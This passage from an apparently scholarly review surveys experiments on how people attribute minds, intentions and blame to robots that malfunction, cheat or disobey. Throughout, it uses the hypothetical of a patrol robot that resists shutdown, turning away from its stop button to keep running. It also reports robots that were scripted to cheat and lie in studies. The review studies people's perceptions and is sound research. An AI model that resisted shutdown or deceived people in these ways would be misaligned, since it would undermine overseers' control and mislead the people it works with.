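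Both questionnaires supplied ready-made explanations. De Graaf and Malle (2019), in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, looked at how people word their own. Someone might say that a robot turned back "because it thought the door was locked", which names a mental state, or just "because the door was locked", which still implies that the robot registered the lock, since a locked door would not physically turn it around. A researcher who counted only words such as "thinks" and "wants" would therefore miss some mental explanations. The study found that people explain robots' behaviour with largely the same conceptual tools they use for other people's, though not in quite the same proportions.

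### Wanting to keep running and having a mind

A robot that stays on after a stop command may seem to want to keep running. In *How AI's Self-Prolongation Influences People's Perceptions of Its Autonomous Mind*, Vuong, La and colleagues (2023) examined whether people who believe an AI wants to keep running also believe that it has a mind. They analysed a 2018 online survey of 266 US residents. Respondents rated their agreement that an AI "seeks continued functioning" and that it "has a mind of its own", from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). They also rated how familiar they were with interacting with AI, from 1 (extremely familiar) to 5 (not familiar at all).

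The coefficients that Vuong and colleagues estimated give this equation for a respondent's expected answer:

Mind = 1.12 + 0.58 × Continue − 0.06 × Familiarity × Continue

A high familiarity score means little familiarity, so the minus sign means that the link between Continue and Mind is stronger among people more familiar with AI. For someone extremely familiar with AI, each extra point on Continue goes with 0.58 − 0.06 = 0.52 extra points on Mind. For someone with no familiarity at all, it goes with 0.58 − 0.30 = 0.28. Complete agreement that the AI seeks to keep functioning, compared with complete disagreement, therefore goes with about 2.1 more points of belief in a mind for the first person and 1.1 for the second. When the researchers reran the analysis with a starting assumption against any effect, the two coefficients shrank from 0.58 and −0.06 to 0.48 and −0.04.

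The survey is correlational. Vuong and colleagues describe the belief about continued functioning as influencing the belief about mind, but the data would look the same if people who already credited an AI with a mind then assumed that it wanted to survive, or if some respondents simply agreed with most flattering statements about AI. Familiarity also appears in the equation only multiplied by Continue. If people familiar with AI rated AI minds higher regardless of what they thought about continued functioning, this could only appear in the model as a steeper slope. The finding about familiarity is therefore much less secure than the main association.

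Each respondent also chose which AI to judge. According to Shank and Gott's *People's self-reported encounters of Perceiving Mind in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which documents the data, they first described an AI they had dealt with in a situation that suggested some aspect of mind. The prompts they chose from included an AI that seemed to plan, remember, surprise them or feel distress. Someone who thinks the patrol robot is trying to stay on will probably credit it with more of a mind than someone who blames a bad switch. But the survey didn't present anyone with a machine that ignored an order to stop, so it can't show whether a refusal would lead people to believe the machine has a mind.

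### Robots that cheat and robots that miscount

In the experiment closest to a choice between malfunction and wrongdoing, Elaine Short, Justin Hart and colleagues at Yale had people play rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a small humanoid robot, in 2010. Hart's lecture slides, *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, describe three conditions. In the control condition, the robot played 20 rounds fairly. In the "verbal cheat" condition, it claimed a win on three of the rounds when it had lost. In the other cheating condition, it saw the player's hand and then changed its own gesture to one that won. In both kinds of cheating, the robot claimed a win it had not earned, so the damage to the player was the same.

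*Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014), which built on the experiment, reports that players in the two cheating conditions rated the interaction as less fair and less honest than players in the control condition did. Players also seemed to attribute more mental states to a robot that cheated. According to later accounts, they tended to put the false announcement down to a malfunction but call the changed gesture cheating.

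This difference makes sense if people consider how easily a fault could have produced what they saw. A robot that misreads the player's fingers, or plays the wrong recording, will announce a false result without pursuing any goal. To cheat with its hand, the robot has to recognise the player's gesture, select the one that beats it, and move in time. A fault that switched a losing hand at random to one of the other two gestures would produce a win only half the time and a tie otherwise, so a fault is hard to believe after a few switches that all end in wins. Changing the gesture also gives the robot a second way to win when the first is about to fail, which makes it a small example of Heider's equifinality.

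Unlike a false announcement, the change of gesture also altered the game itself. The experiment can't separate the effect of this from the effects of the other differences. It also had no condition in which the robot changed its gesture and lost. If players had called that a malfunction, it would have been good evidence that they were considering whether the change helped the robot.

Ullman and colleagues showed participants videos of a person or a small humanoid robot playing the board game Battleship. The 179 participants left after exclusions each watched an honest game and a dishonest one, in which the player moved a ship out of the line of fire and called the shot a miss. Intentionality ratings on a seven-point scale rose from 5.02 to 5.81 when the person cheated, but only from 4.91 to 5.29 when the robot did. The difference between these increases could be chance (p = .09). Viewers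 lost almost as much trust in the robot as in the person (the robot's trustworthiness rating fell from 5.63 to 2.36), although cheating hardly made the robot seem more deliberate. Even the honest robot scored close to 5 for intentionality, which left little room for a large rise. Ullman and colleagues also suspect that the intentionality item was confusing.

People react differently to different norm violations by robots. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (2020), 80 people played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a robot that cheated, cursed, insulted them or, as a control, stretched its hand. All three violations provoked strong emotional reactions, but participants spoke more to the robot only after it had cheated. Some researchers have proposed that people are especially alert to being cheated. Participants may also have spoken more because cheating, unlike swearing,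 gave them something to dispute. A robot's refusal to shut down also gives its supervisor something she may want to dispute, but unlike a cheating robot, it has not gained anything at her expense.

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), forty undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. According to *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013), this included a short lesson about bonsai trees, a compliment to the student and a dry joke. The student then played a scavenger hunt for a $20 prize. Time magazine reported that the game was rigged. Robovie always said the student had found too few of the seven items to win the prize, however many they had found. When students objected, it said that it never made mistakes like that. It also told them that the judgement was its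 responsibility.

Each student then sat through a 50-minute interview. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) reports that 26 of the 40 students (65 percent) said Robovie was at least partly to blame, and that some had accused the robot of lying or cheating. With only 40 students, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly four fifths. The interviewers asked the same questions about a human and a vending machine. On average, students held Robovie less accountable than they would a human but more accountable than a vending machine.

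The 65% of students who held Robovie accountable may have done so without thinking that it had lied. In Malle and colleagues' theory, people can blame an agent for something unintended, such as a careless count. Robovie had also claimed responsibility, and some students may have taken it at its word. Kahn and colleagues did not vary the apparent cause of the wrong score, so nobody knows how much the 65% would have dropped if, for example, the robot's camera had visibly come loose during the game.

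Nico and Robovie both announced a false result, but Nico's opponents tended to see a malfunction, while some of Robovie's students saw a lie. The most important difference may be that Robovie stood by its count after hearing the student's objection. A sensor error explains the wrong count, but it is a poorer explanation of why the robot stood by it. Robovie had also made conversation for a quarter of an hour beforehand, and $20 was at stake. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to any one of these features, and they asked participants different questions.

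The patrol robot's first failure to stop is more like Nico's false announcement, since a broken part easily explains it. Some robots in experiments have objected to being switched off. If the patrol robot did the same, replying to the second press that it had a round to finish, it would be much closer to Robovie.

### A breakdown that nobody planned

Researchers had arranged for all these robots to misbehave, but the robot in *Movement acts in breakdown situations* (Schulz, Soma and Holthaus, 2021) got stuck by accident. The experiment was meant to test whether people would think differently of a robot that sped up and slowed down gradually. Thirty-eight participants tidied up cups in a research house at the University of Hertfordshire with the help of Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm and a camera in its head. Fetch drove between three stations, collected the cups in a basket and brought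 round a questionnaire.

Fetch had trouble finding a path on 8 or 9% of its trips (the published counts differ slightly), and 31 participants saw this happen at least once. The robot stood still while its head moved up and down. If it found a path within 25 seconds, it drove off. Otherwise, it turned a full circle on the spot and then usually continued. A participant who had just put a cup in the basket could wait about 40 seconds without an explanation. Someone standing beside Fetch would face much the same puzzle as someone standing beside the patrol robot, which keeps going when it should have stopped.

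Participants explained the behaviour of the robot, Fetch, in different ways. One wrote that it had checked its surroundings thoroughly before moving, and another that it seemed to need more time to make a decision. A third thought it was taking extra precautions and so doing the job more safely. Others thought it was confused, and when nothing went wrong on the next trip, one of them decided it had become more confident. Several comments came closer to describing a malfunction. To one woman, the pauses and the unexpected circle made it seem "as if the robot lost control", and another participant suspected that Fetch could no longer sense the room properly.

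Schulz and colleagues sorted the comments into overlapping themes. They counted 51 that used words for the actions or states of sentient beings, 53 about how competently Fetch did its job, and 23 about its form or body parts. These counts don't show how many people saw the behaviour as a fault. They include comments on trips without any trouble, and the questionnaire asked what participants thought of how the robot handled the task, which invites remarks about competence.

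The participants who thought Fetch was checking its surroundings were roughly right, because its head moved so that the camera there could help the navigation software look for a path. A fault explanation was also partly right, because the software failed to find a path in time. But the oddest movement, the circle Fetch then made, was a recovery routine working as designed.

Some participants found the delays annoying or unsettling, but none of the comments that Schulz and colleagues quote accuse Fetch of holding people up deliberately. Participants who attributed something like a mind to the robot mostly saw it as innocent, either careful or confused. Fetch had nothing to gain from a pause, whereas Nico won by changing its hand. This suggests that an observer who starts to describe a misbehaving robot in mental terms has not necessarily begun to accuse it. For example, the supervisor might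 say that the patrol robot hasn't noticed her, which both explains its behaviour by what it knows and excuses it.

Together, the live encounters suggest that if the robot continues an unchanged routine, pauses for a long time or moves without any visible purpose, she could still see a fault, or think the robot is confused. She is more likely to see intention if the robot does something new when she tries to stop it, if that action keeps it running, and if it persists after she objects. When the robot swings its back away from her hand, it shows the first two of these cues, as Nico did when it changed its gesture. The cues help predict what people will think, which may be wrong. No experiment has varied them one at a time on the same robot, so their relative strength is unknown.

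### Whether talk of minds shows belief in them

A participant who writes that Fetch was confused may believe that the robot really was confused, or she may have picked the handiest word for a machine that stood still and nodded. Thellman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cartoon in which Donald Duck chases two chipmunks that are after his pancakes. Viewers understand that he is angry and wants to keep the pancakes, without believing that he exists. Thellman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their questionnaire whether a student believed that the robot had intentions or only followed the story as viewers follow the cartoon. Marchesi and colleagues similarly concede that people may only treat robots "as if" they had mental states.

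People's comments do not settle the matter either. Schulz and colleagues noticed that many participants hedged, writing that it "felt like" or "seemed" as though the robot was doing something lifelike. Some used mental words without any sign of unease. Others seemed reluctant to use them, but either could not find better words or did not look for any. Everyday language has few neutral verbs for what Fetch did with its head, and even "looking" suggests a creature that sees.

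People who write "as if" are not always denying that the robot has a mind. The participant who wrote "as if the robot lost control" was hedging a description of a fault, and she surely did not mean that the robot's control was fictional. People also hedge because they do not know the cause. A speaker who uses no mental verb may still not have ruled out mental states, as the example of the locked door showed.

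Datteri (2025) writes that, on one reading of Dennett's view, two people who ascribe exactly the same beliefs and desires to a robot will predict the same behaviour, even if only one of them thinks those states really exist. He also quotes Thellman and Ziemke's claim that people tend to explain robots by mental states "without reflecting on the reality of those states". If that is right, many people have no settled belief for a questionnaire to uncover, and those asked in an interview whether the robot really wanted something may make up an answer on the spot.

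Better evidence of belief comes from judgements that people don't need to make to predict a robot's behaviour, such as blame. People also say that a vending machine has stolen their money, so Kahn and colleagues' comparison of Robovie with one is useful here. If blaming Robovie had been only a figure of speech, students should have held the two equally accountable, but they held Robovie more accountable. This doesn't prove that they thought it had a mind like their own, since a student could play along with a chatty robot for an hour and still judge it harshly, as a filmgoer does with a villain. It does show that the blame depended on something about the robot.

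The students' arguments with Robovie are weaker evidence. A student has reason to argue even if she believes only that arguing might change the robot's verdict, since $20 depends on it. Similarly, a supervisor who shouts at the patrol robot may only be hoping that it responds to speech.

A more direct test would ask people to explain a robot's behaviour, then ask whether the mental states they mentioned were real, and check whether the answer changed anything else they said. For example, two supervisors could both tell a colleague that the patrol robot wants to finish its round, and both expect it to turn away from anyone who reaches for the stop button. One might mean this literally, and the other only that the software ranks the round above the stop command. The colleague would probably not discover the difference until he asked each of them who was to blame.

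## What perceived intention does to ratings of wrongness and blame

Two supervisors who disagree about blaming a robot may disagree only about what it knew. Experimenters can control for this by telling participants what a robot knew, or showing them behaviour that suggests it, before asking how wrong the act was and how much blame the robot deserves. Most of these experiments involve robots that hurt people or could have, and none involves a robot refusing to shut down.

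### What the robot knew

For *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer adapted Cushman's design. In their story, a farming company leaves its potato fields to Jarvis, who uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the local groundwater. Jarvis is an employee in some versions, a subcontracting firm in others, and in the rest a robot with artificial intelligence that makes its own decisions. In half of the versions Jarvis knows about the pollution, and in the other half he does not. The outcome depends on the weather. In a dry season many people fall seriously ill, while in a rainy one the fertilizer is so diluted that nobody does.

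Each of 513 participants in the United States read one of the 12 versions. They used seven-point scales to rate how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how strongly they agreed that he knew he would pollute the water and that he wanted to. For each rating, the table gives the share of the variation that each factor explained, excluding variation explained by the other factors.

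| Rating | Whether Jarvis knew | Whether people fell ill | Whether Jarvis was a person, a firm or a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 19% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Blame | 22% | 0.2% | 4% |
| He knew | 57% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| He wanted to | 13% | 0% | 0.6% |

Participants called the action wrong if Jarvis knew about the pollution and not wrong if he didn't. Their judgments of wrongness were almost the same for the robot and the person, but they blamed the robot somewhat less. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, which compares a robot pilot with a human one, people in the United States, Japan and Germany also rated the two pilots' action about equally wrong but held the robot less responsible. The gap in responsibility was 0.62 standard deviations in the United States and 1.22 in Germany. Even so, the robot's average responsibility rating was above the middle of the scale.

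Stuart and Kneer tested whether people who say a robot "knew" something mean only that it stored the data. They asked participants to rate four statements about Jarvis: that he knew, that he "knew" (in quotation marks), that he had information, and that he was aware. If participants meant only that the robot stored the data, they should have preferred the cautious statements more for the robot than for the person, but they did not. The test isn't conclusive, since someone who uses "knew" loosely of machines has no reason to reject any of the four statements.

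Nobody told participants what Jarvis wanted. They were somewhat more inclined to think he wanted to pollute the water if he knew he was doing it, but their average rating stayed below the midpoint in every version. So people can judge that a robot acted wrongly without thinking it wanted the harm. By analogy, a supervisor who is sure that the patrol robot registered her stop command may call its refusal wrong without thinking it wanted to defy her. Stuart and Kneer also asked whether Jarvis polluted the water intentionally, but they do not report the answers, so their experiment links moral judgement to knowledge and only indirectly to intention.

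Oddly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. People usually blame human agents more when someone is harmed, and participants did blame the employee and the firm more for illness if Jarvis had not known about the pollution. These opposite effects partly cancel out, which helps to explain why illness seems irrelevant to blame in the table.

Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that people look for a human who is really responsible after serious harm, but not after a near miss. They also suggest that people use blame to change future behaviour, so they may direct it at the robot after a near miss and at the human whose behaviour they see as the real cause after a disaster. If the effect is real, the supervisor might respond to a visitor's broken foot by focusing less on the patrol robot and more on whoever maintains it. A robot that learned from people's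 blame would also learn the wrong lesson, because people would criticise it less for worse results.

But the evidence for this reversal is weak. If illness made no difference to how much people blame a robot, a gap this large would still appear by chance about 5% of the time in the versions where Jarvis knew, and about 8% of the time in those where he did not.

### What the robot could understand

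The reversal did not recur when the same researchers used the story again in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021). This time Jarvis was always a robot who was aware of a 20% chance that the fertilizer would pollute the groundwater, and the study varied his abilities instead. The basic Jarvis had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. A more capable Jarvis had those two concepts as well, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most capable Jarvis also had something like emotions, such as "distress", which he had learned by association with a low battery or an overheated motor.

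Kneer and Stuart measured recklessness by asking the 347 participants how far they agreed that Jarvis knew he was putting people's health at risk. The robot's abilities explained 35% of the variation in recklessness ratings and 13% of the variation in blame. Participants saw the basic robot as much less reckless and less blameworthy than the other two, which they hardly distinguished from each other, so the quasi-emotions apparently added nothing. Whether anyone fell ill did not reliably affect how much participants blamed the robot.

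Kneer and Stuart conclude that people begin to blame a machine once it has a theory of mind, the ability to represent what others think and feel. The experiment can't show this, because the more capable Jarvis was also given language and the concept of human health. A robot without that concept can hardly know that it is endangering anyone's health, so the low recklessness ratings may only show that participants understood the story. The results do support the broader claim that people blame a robot less if it could not have understood the harm. This fits Malle and colleagues' condition that a blameworthy agent must be able to understand norms.

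However, participants thought it about equally wrong for each version of Jarvis to use the fertilizer, whatever his abilities. In the earlier experiment, ignorance had made the act seem less wrong as well as the agent less blameworthy. One possible reason for the difference is that even the basic Jarvis now knew that he might pollute the water. Another is that "it was wrong for Jarvis to use the new fertilizer" can mean that using it was a bad decision, which is true however little he understood. People might similarly call a patrol robot's refusal to stop wrong but not blame it much if it registered the command without any notion of authority.

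### Dropping a toy and throwing it away

Neither story about Jarvis includes a robot that tries to do the right thing and fails. *When robots appear to have a mind* (van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019) reports the experiment that comes closest to comparing a fault with unwillingness. The experiment was based on the psychologist Bernard Weiner's theory that people see effort as under a person's control and ability as outside it. A student who fails an exam despite working hard gets more sympathy than one who went out partying.

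Sixty-three people recruited at a university watched seven short films of NAO, a small humanoid robot, failing at tasks. In one film, NAO was supposed to put a toy giraffe in a box. Thirty-one participants saw the giraffe slip from its hands, as if the robot lacked the ability. The other 32 saw it grasp the giraffe and then throw it away, which the researchers intended as a lack of effort. After each film, participants answered five questions about the robot's agency, meaning its control over the situation and its ability to make its own decisions. Ten more questions covered blame, feelings towards the robot and what the participants would do with it. All the scales ran from 1 to 5.

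| Rating | Robot seemed unable | Robot seemed unwilling | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.12 | 2.80 | 18% |
| Blame | 1.55 | 2.04 | 9% |
| Disappointment | 1.18 | 1.53 | 14% |
| Anger | 2.30 | 2.48 | no reliable difference |
| Wanting to put the robot away | 1.81 | 1.94 | no reliable difference |

Agency and blame followed the pattern Weiner's theory predicts, but the absolute level of blame stayed low. Asking ten separate questions also makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance. After a strict correction for this, the difference in disappointment (p = .003) remains significant, but the difference in blame (p = .019) does not.

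Participants' other reactions did not follow the same pattern as blame. According to Weiner, people tend to get angry at a person who fails for lack of effort, and may refuse to help. The participants who saw NAO throw the giraffe away were no angrier than the others, no less willing to help, and no more eager to shut the robot off and put it away. So even if the patrol robot's refusal looks deliberate, it may not provoke the hostility that a defiant employee would.

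NAO looks more defiant than lazy when it takes a firm grip on a toy and hurls it across the room, so the films are more relevant to a shutdown refusal than the label "lack of effort" suggests. But van der Woerdt and Haselager did not separately check that viewers saw the robot as unwilling. A viewer could also have assumed that a programmer had entered the wrong position for the box.

The researchers raise a rival explanation, that throwing a toy away is more surprising than dropping it. When they adjusted for how predictable participants found the robot, the differences in blame and disappointment disappeared, and the difference in agency shrank but remained. This does not prove that surprise caused the blame, since a robot may be surprising because it seems to have its own aims. Separating surprise from perceived intention would require a film in which the robot fails in a bizarre but obviously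 accidental way.

### Wrong without seeming intentional

Ratings followed a different pattern when the robot was more violent. In *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, Swiderska and Küster (2020) had 125 people read about a care robot and an elderly man who trips. The robot attacks him in some versions and fails to support him in others. On a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right), the attack averaged 2.42 and the failure to help 4.38. But participants rated the two as similarly intentional. On a scale from 1 (definitely accidental) to 7 (definitely intentional), the attack averaged 2.86 and the failure to help 2.40, a difference that could be due to chance.

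Participants condemned the attack but rated it on the accidental side of the scale. They may have thought that a care robot that attacks its patient must be broken. If so, many of them saw the event as both a wrong and a malfunction. Their ratings of wrongness may also have reflected how terrible the event was, because an attack on an old man is worse than a missed catch, whatever the cause.

In a second experiment, 112 people saw pictures instead. They rated a robot hitting the man with a club as more intentional (5.89) than one stretching out its arms to him (4.71) or one doing nothing (4.92). A weapon is a strong sign of purpose, but the high score for the robot doing nothing is harder to explain. It suggests that participants interpreted the intentionality question in different ways.

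Swiderska and Küster were mainly interested in how much mind people attribute to robots, and found that they attribute less to a harmful one. Readers of the first story thought the attacking robot had less agency and consciousness than the one that failed to help. This resembles dehumanization, in which people deny human qualities to someone who has behaved badly. Viewers of the NAO films gave the worse-behaved robot more credit for agency, but the two questionnaires measured different things. They rated NAO's control and independent decisions, whereas Swiderska and Küster's agency scale included understanding other people and telling right from wrong.

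A patrol robot that shields its stop button without understanding the supervisor's authority could score high on the first kind of agency and low on the second.

### Good and bad side effects

People's moral judgements can also affect how intentional an act seems to them. The philosopher Joshua Knobe showed this in 2003 with two versions of a story about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme. In both versions, the chairman knows the programme will affect the environment and says he doesn't care. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally when the programme harms it, but most say he did not help it intentionally when the programme helps it. Researchers use the term "side-effect effect" for this tendency to see bad side effects as more intentional than good ones.

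If the patrol robot ignores the stop button to cover more metres, its extra round could have a harmful side effect, such as blocking a fire exit, or a helpful one, such as frightening off a burglar. If people judged the robot as they judge the chairman, they would say that it blocked the exit intentionally but did not protect the warehouse intentionally.

Seven experiments in *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) tested whether good or bad consequences affect how people rate a robot's intentionality and moral responsibility. Participants rated a human agent higher on both when the consequences were bad. When the agent was a robot described in mental terms, bad consequences raised only the ratings of moral responsibility.

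Ratings of responsibility can change even when perceived intention doesn't, because people also blame agents for carelessness, and bad results raised blame directly in Cushman's experiments. A participant might therefore hold the robot responsible for a blocked exit as she would a careless driver. Or she may have taken "responsible" to mean only that the robot caused the problem. The researchers later clarified their responsibility question, probably because they found it somewhat ambiguous.

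When the researchers clarified the question and removed the descriptions of mental states, the asymmetry reversed. Participants now rated good consequences as more intentional and more worthy of praise, for both robots and humans. The researchers suggest that people interpret actions charitably when the story doesn't mention a guilty state of mind. This is plausible, but the new question may account for some of the change.

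Swiderska and Küster also varied whether the story described only the robot's actions or its inner states as well, and found no significant effect on wrongness, intentionality or perceived mind. Only about 31 people read each version, too few to detect a small effect, and readers may have judged the robot's attack on an old man harshly however it was worded. The evidence on wording is therefore mixed. It would still be sensible to write "did not stop" in an incident log, rather than "decided not to stop", until someone knows whether the robot made a decision.

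### How perceived agency changes the weight of harm

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, studied how people combine intention and harm when they judge wrongness. They described a character called Alice as a person or as one of four machines, which differed in whether they had agency (the ability to plan and act) and whether they had experience (the ability to feel). The analysis included 625 British participants, who rated how wrong, harmful and intentional Alice's action was in each of nine situations, such as digging through a grave she had not noticed, plagiarising song lyrics, or giving women smaller pay rises.

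The researchers used these ratings to estimate equations for wrongness (W) from harm (H) and intention (I), each on a scale from 0 to 1:

Person: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI

Machine with high agency: W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI

Machine with low agency: W = 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I

Putting extreme values into the equations shows what they imply.

| Action | Person | High-agency machine | Low-agency machine |
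|---|---|---|---|
| Very harmful accident (H = 1, I = 0) | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Harmless but fully intended (H = 0, I = 1) | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Very harmful and fully intended (H = 1, I = 1) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

People judge a serious accident much more harshly if a low-agency machine causes it than if a person does, but the difference nearly disappears when the machine has more agency. Experience, meaning the capacity to feel, had no effect that appeared in both versions of the analysis. Zhang and colleagues conclude that as a machine seems more able to plan and act, people put less weight on the harm it does and more on its intentions, as they do with other people.

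The paper's conclusion about harm is better supported than its conclusion about intention. The paper's equations leave out a term that was reliable only in the version of the analysis that accounts for how harshly each participant judges in general. When the term is restored and the machine's experience is set to zero, intention at the typical level of harm has less weight for a high-agency machine than for a low-agency one (about 0.26 against 0.41). Restoring the term changes the conclusion about intention, so that conclusion needs another test.

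A shutdown refusal often belongs in the middle row of the table, since it may be deliberate but harm nobody. For that row, the published equations predict the same moderate wrongness for both kinds of machine, so they don't predict that a harmless refusal would look worse if the robot seemed more capable. However, something went wrong in all nine scenarios used to produce the equations, so they may not apply to harmless refusals.

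### Autonomy and threat

People may also find a robot threatening without blaming it for anything. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 2,702 participants in total, about a fictional assistant called Corion. Some participants read that Corion was autonomous, acting independently and changing its own goals, while others read that it was sentient, with sensations and moods. The researchers then asked participants whether AI in general might harm people, including future generations.

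Describing Corion as autonomous raised this sense of threat in all three experiments that varied autonomy. The effects were small (roughly 0.28, 0.24 and 0.11 standard deviations), and the smallest came from the largest experiment. Describing Corion as sentient raised it in the one experiment that varied sentience alone, but not in the two that varied both traits, possibly because people who read only about sentience assume that autonomy comes with it. Participants in the sentience-only experiment did rate a sentient Corion as considerably more autonomous than a non-sentient one.

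The autonomous Corion was described as able to turn itself on at any time, for example when a breeze cooled the room, while the non-autonomous Corion never could. No other experiment here came closer to testing a machine that controls its own power. But this was only one of seven statements about autonomy, so its share of the effect can't be determined. The autonomous Corion also wasn't defying anyone when it turned itself on. Participants who read about it were no more in favour of banning advanced AI.

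Autonomy can also affect blame. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave an autonomous robot more blame or credit for a result, even when its autonomous behaviour had not directly contributed to the task. The supervisor may blame the patrol robot more for ignoring the button if it usually chooses its own route than if it follows a fixed one, even if the cause is the same broken switch.

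### From description to blame

These findings suggest that people who read about a robot or watch it act form a belief about what it knew or intended, then use that belief to judge the act and the robot. Because the researchers assigned descriptions, pictures and films at random, there is good evidence that these can change both beliefs about a robot's mind and moral judgements. The evidence that the beliefs cause the judgements is much weaker.

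The stories about Jarvis come closest to testing that step, because they stated what he knew. But participants who read that he knew about the pollution also became more likely to think that he wanted it, and either belief could have raised blame. Participants who watched the films of NAO rated both agency and blame afterward. The two ratings were very closely correlated (0.82), and the difference in blame between the groups vanished when van der Woerdt and Haselager adjusted for agency. We would expect this if seeing agency leads people to blame, but we might also see it if people who already felt like blaming the robot then described it as being in control, as Alicke's model of blame would suggest.

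The published correlations allow a rough check in the other direction. If blame came first and fully explained the agency ratings, adjusting for blame should remove the difference in agency. Instead, the adjustment only lowers the share of variation explained from 18% to about 12%. This slightly favours the order from agency to blame, but the comparison is tilted towards that result. Blame was measured with a single question, which is noisier than the five-question average used for agency, and adjusting for a noisier measure removes less of a difference.

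Researchers could test whether perceived intention changes ratings of wrongness and blame by showing everyone the same film, in which the patrol robot keeps rolling after the supervisor presses the button. They would then tell some viewers that an engineer had found a corroded contact, and others that the robot had received the command but had put covering more distance ahead of obeying it. Everyone would rate wrongness, blame and defectiveness on separate scales. Any difference between the groups would come from the explanation, since the robot's behaviour and the damage would be the same.

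### What stories about harm can show about refusal

The findings about knowledge are the easiest of these results to apply to shutdown refusals. Whether Jarvis knew he was polluting the water in the first fertilizer story corresponds to whether the warehouse robot registered the order to stop. If people apply the same reasoning, they should judge a refusal more harshly when the robot received the order than when the signal never reached its controller. But Jarvis's ignorance is not quite a malfunction, because all his parts worked. A robot could also receive the order and fail to stop because a relay had welded shut. People might then treat it like someone who hears a shouted warning but cannot move.

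The findings on intention are harder to apply to robots that refuse to shut down, because Jarvis pollutes the water as a side effect of growing potatoes, whereas the metre-counting robot stays on in order to reach its goal. None of the experiments separated an intention to disobey from an intention to injure.

The norm is also less clear when a robot refuses to shut down. Almost everyone agrees that poisoning a village's water is wrong, so participants only had to decide how far Jarvis was at fault. Someone judging a refusal must also decide whether the robot should have obeyed, and a robot has good reason to keep running if it is leading a cleaner out of the smoke.

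## When refusing an order is judged right or wrong

When people think a robot refused an order on purpose, they also consider its reason before condemning it. Even if everyone in the warehouse agrees that the patrol robot registered the stop order and deliberately kept going, those who know it was leading a cleaner out of the smoke may still approve. Perceived intention raised blame in stories where a robot had no good excuse for harming people. In several other experiments, the robot had an excuse for defying an order.

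### A nurse who will not use force

*Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) uses a story set in a Finnish hospital in 2035. Lena is an experienced human nurse in some versions and an advanced nursing robot in others. A patient in compulsory treatment refuses a medicine. The chief physician, whose instructions Lena must follow, has told her that the patient has to take it, but Lena knows that the patient could do without it. She either forces the patient to take it or defies the physician and respects the patient's wishes. The robot "calculates" which course is better, so readers would be unlikely to mistake its refusal to obey for a malfunction.

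Participants rated the nurse's conduct on ten seven-point items, which the researchers combined into one score. The abstract reports 2,150 participants across the four experiments, but the samples described in the text add up to 1,884.

In all four experiments, nurses who refused scored higher on average than nurses who obeyed, and the gap was larger when the nurse was a robot. In the first experiment, a robot that forced the patient to take the medicine scored 0.97 points lower than a human who did the same, while a robot and a human who refused scored about equally. People can therefore approve of a robot that deliberately refuses an order from the person in charge.

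One of the other three experiments described the nurse either as precise and praised by colleagues or as making constant mistakes. Competence did not explain why people disliked force from a robot, since the robot scored 0.58 points below the human when both were competent and 0.68 below when both were not. But a record of mistakes lowered scores in general, and most for nurses who refused. Participants even preferred an incompetent human nurse to follow the order. If the same holds for shutdown, a robot that has been making mistakes, which is the kind people try to switch off, will get little credit for overruling its supervisor.

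Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that a nurse's competence or likeability matters when people judge humans but not when they judge robots. Their figures only partly support this, because the overall effect of competence did not differ reliably between the human and the robot. They base their conclusion partly on an additional experiment with 403 people, in which the unpopular robot needed constant recharging and software updates. These problems made no detectable difference to its scores, so people may ignore signs of poor functioning when they judge a robot's decisions. However, a flat battery gives people little reason to doubt a robot's judgement, and the researchers acknowledge that the experiment had little statistical power.

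In another experiment, the patient was either unchanged the next day or dead from a sudden illness, which the story did not link to the nurse's decision. Nurses scored lower if the patient died, whether they had used force or refused. The robot that used force still scored below the human who did, by 0.56 points if the patient lived and 0.70 if the patient died. A supervisor may similarly think worse of a robot's refusal because of an accident that the refusal did not cause.

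In the last experiment, the physician giving the order was either a human or an AI. People still disliked force more from a robot than from a human. They approved of refusal somewhat more when the order came from the AI, and most of all when the nurse who defied the AI was a robot. This suggests that the authority of the person giving the order matters, so people may be less accepting of a patrol robot that refuses to stop, since its order comes from a human supervisor.

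These results are weaker evidence about disobedience than they seem, because a nurse who disobeyed also spared the patient. Participants may have approved of the mercy rather than the defiance. Laakasuo and colleagues mention this possibility, and the wording of the scale makes it more likely. Five of the ten items mention the patient, for example one about whether the nurse respected the patient's rights, and none mentions the physician or the order. A participant could therefore rate Lena highly on every item and still think she had been insubordinate.

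Before the experiments, an anthropologist interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, about a version in which the robot uses force. Most disliked what it did, but they were adamant that the robot was not responsible. Two thirds held the physician or the programmer responsible. When they imagined a human nurse instead, about half held the nurse responsible. Some thought force from a human would be worse, because she would know what she was doing. Others preferred a human because she could question the order and ask the physician what it was for, which they doubted a robot could do.

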